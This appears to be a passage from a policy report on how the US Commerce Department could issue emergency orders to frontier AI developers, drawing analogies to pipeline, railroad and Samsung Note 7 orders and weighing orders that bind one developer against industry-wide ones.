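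Commerce could also approve each firm's written plan and deliver the order to each company directly. New York will require large frontier developers to file disclosures, and the Illinois draft would bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state from 2027 without a current disclosure statement. These filings would give Commerce something like PHMSA's address list for pipelines.

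Publication is harder. Naming the flawed program would show hackers where to look, but a secret order would leave its smaller users unprotected. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the order's existence, legal basis and general terms at once, then add the technical details when the full repair is available.

The most important difference is the effect on customers. If the government shuts down one developer's model, many users can switch to another, but if it shuts down all five, a hospital or bank that depends on them may have no replacement. Commerce should therefore have to consider the effect on customers, as PHMSA does for pipelines. It should also avoid shutdowns where it can, as the hypothetical order does by letting models keep running with the partial fix.

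### Competitors and careful firms

An order that restricts only one developer can send its customers to rivals whose models may be just as risky. Third Way notes that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 after another company discovered a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but had not determined that Anthropic's Fable was riskier than other models. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

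Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but industry-wide orders do have a real advantage here. If Commerce had been required to apply its standard to every developer, it would have had to decide whether this kind of jailbreak was dangerous enough to stop the whole industry. If it was, restricting only Anthropic left most of the danger in place. If it wasn't, Commerce should not have restricted Anthropic either, unless Fable was unusually dangerous in a way Commerce did not explain.

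An industry-wide order also needs written terms that companies can read, whereas an official can negotiate privately with a single company. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter article written during the June restrictions, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission to release a model.

Restricting only the company that reports a theft would also give companies a reason to delay reporting or to interpret the reporting duty narrowly. Under an industry-wide order, Firm A would still suffer some embarrassment, but its rivals would have to do the same work. If installing the fix takes two days out of a 100-day training run, a firm that acts alone falls two days behind, but the affected firms roughly keep their positions if they all install it at once.

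However, the careful firms have a fair complaint. Suppose Firm C paid for stronger protection and encrypted its weights with keys that the cluster program could not reach. Requiring it to do everything the others did would waste some of its money and reduce the reward for being careful. Firm E, which doesn't use the program at all, would have an even stronger complaint if the order covered all frontier developers.

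FRA dealt with this problem well in 2005 by exempting railroads that already had an equally safe method. Commerce could do the same for Firm C, and an order limited to firms that use the program wouldn't cover Firm E. The exemption should take effect when a firm certifies that it qualifies, so that careful firms don't have to wait for an official to agree, and there should be a penalty for false certification. Commerce could also impose extra duties on Firm A alone, such as an outside investigation of the theft.

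### Foreign developers

A US order can reach a foreign developer that keeps its model on computers in the United States. It can probably also reach one that serves American customers from abroad, because the government could bar the developer from the US market if it refused to comply. The order would have little effect on a company with no computers, staff or customers in the country.

New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's does not expressly require a connection with California and may reach further, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A federal order should state its reach explicitly. The hypothetical order should cover clusters in the United States and those that US companies control abroad, since a thief can copy weights just as easily from a data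 center in another country.

Sacks objected that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not adopt the same constraints. This is a serious argument against a long halt on releasing or training models, but a much weaker one against an order to fix a security flaw. The fix takes a few days of work, and leaving the flaw open might let a foreign competitor obtain an American model.

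When widely used software has a flaw, the best way to reach foreign developers may be to ask their governments to act. In 2013, Canada and the United States issued separate emergency rules on unattended trains within ten days of each other. The EU's AI Office or a national regulator could do something similar, but only if US officials shared the technical details quickly.

### The Samsung order and models that nobody can recall

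Once thieves have Firm A's weights, no order to Firm A can get them back. An order to the developer also can't recall an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The developer can remove the file from its website but can't delete other people's copies. In either case, the government might have to issue orders to the people who use the model or the companies that help them run it.

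DOT took a similar step with a phone in 2016. In September, Samsung and the Consumer Product Safety Commission recalled certain Galaxy Note 7 phones because their batteries could overheat and catch fire. Some of the replacement phones overheated too. On October 11, Samsung stopped making and selling the phone because it could not identify the cause. Two days later, the recall expanded to every Note 7.

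On October 14 DOT used its power over hazardous cargo to issue an emergency order, which the Federal Register (2016) reproduces in full. From noon the next day, nobody could take a Note 7 on a flight to, from or within the United States, whether in a pocket, in baggage or as cargo. Airlines had to warn passengers just before boarding and turn away anyone who had the phone. If a crew member noticed one during a flight, the passenger had to switch it off and keep it out of the overhead compartment.

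As in several of the railroad cases, DOT had tried advice first. On September 8 the FAA urged passengers not to use or charge the phone on board, and the FAA and PHMSA issued further warnings and guidance before the ban. The order came 36 days after the first warning. In explaining the hazard, DOT argued that a single fire could be deadly and would be worse in the air. It did not say how many phones had caught fire or estimate the chance of a fire on a flight. DOT therefore gave little evidence of how likely a fire was, but the burden on passengers was small and a fire on a plane could kill everyone aboard.

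The order imposed no duties on Samsung as the phone's maker. Samsung had already stopped sales and agreed to a full recall, so the remaining danger came from phones people still had. Airlines were well placed to stop these phones because every passenger has to board through a gate. DOT could also ban the phone from planes without knowing why the batteries failed, whereas an order to repair it would have required a diagnosis.

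In January 2017 DOT dropped the requirement to warn passengers before boarding but kept the ban. According to the amended order in the Federal Register (2017), Samsung had reported that customers returned more than 93 percent of the recalled phones, and a software update was stopping the rest from charging.

For AI models, the companies most like airlines are the cloud providers that rent out chips and the websites that host model files. An emergency order could bar them from running or distributing a particular model. This would stop many casual users and make a large model hard to use for anyone who could not afford the necessary chips. As with the phones, Commerce could act before anyone understood exactly why the model was dangerous.

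But Samsung's problem was much easier. Most owners returned their phones because they wanted a refund and did not want to risk a fire. Someone who stole a model, or downloaded one to commit a crime, has no reason to give it up. The developer can't send an update that disables a copy on a computer someone else controls, and that person can make more copies. A cloud provider could check for files that exactly match a banned model, but a user could avoid detection by altering the weights slightly. The provider might then have to inspect what its customers were running, which would raise privacy concerns that don't arise when an airline checks for a banned phone at the gate.

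An emergency order could also make things worse. *DOT Bans All Samsung Galaxy Note7 Phones from Airplanes* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2016) warned that passengers who hid the phone in checked luggage were increasing the danger. A ban on a popular open-weight model might likewise push some users from large cloud providers, which can watch for misuse, to private machines that nobody can monitor.

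An order of this kind would therefore delay harm at best. It might be worth issuing if a few weeks' delay would let hospitals or power companies repair the weaknesses that the model could exploit, but it is no substitute for a decision before release, when one company still has the only copy.

### The case for binding one developer

Many faults are specific to one AI model. Two developers may train on different data and use different safeguards, so a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on the other. When the fault is in one developer's weights or filters, an order to other companies would make them look for a fault they don't have. FRA's 2025 order on Silverliner IV railcars was narrow for the same reason, and it did not require SEPTA to withdraw the whole fleet during repairs (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). Commerce could similarly let a developer keep a model available while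 it fixed a filter or blocked a certain type of request.

Mistakes also do less harm if an order binds only one firm, and officials will probably make more mistakes with AI models than FRA does with brakes. An industry-wide order based on a misunderstanding could push all developers toward the same bad fix and create a new weakness they share.

Finally, with so few developers, an agency that had good evidence about each of them could do nearly everything it needed with separate orders.

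### The case for binding them all

The best argument against an industry-wide order is that an agency usually starts with good evidence about only one company. But other AI developers may share the same fault because they buy chips and software from the same suppliers, hire each other's researchers and use similar training methods. They probably have more in common than Metro-North and Amtrak did in 2013, at least in how they train and test their models.

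They also face the same pressure to move quickly. Lawfare published an argument that AI risk is at heart a collective action problem, in which each company would accept more caution if the others did too but is reluctant to go first. The article proposes industry bodies under federal supervision, like those that oversee stockbrokers. An emergency order could do part of the same job in a crisis. If five developers would each pause to fix a flaw but fear falling behind, an order requiring all of them to pause would address that fear, which voluntary requests might not.

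This argument is strongest for security flaws, faulty testing methods and unsafe practices inside companies, where the danger comes from something several firms do. It is weaker when one model gives a dangerous answer. At first, though, officials may not know which kind of problem they have. A jailbreak might depend on one model's filters or on a training method everyone uses.

The least disruptive response would be to restrict the model with the known fault and, on the same day, order every other frontier developer to test for that fault and report within five days. The other firms could keep operating while they tested, and if none found the fault, they would have lost only a few days of some engineers' time. If two or three did find it, Commerce would have good evidence for a broader order.
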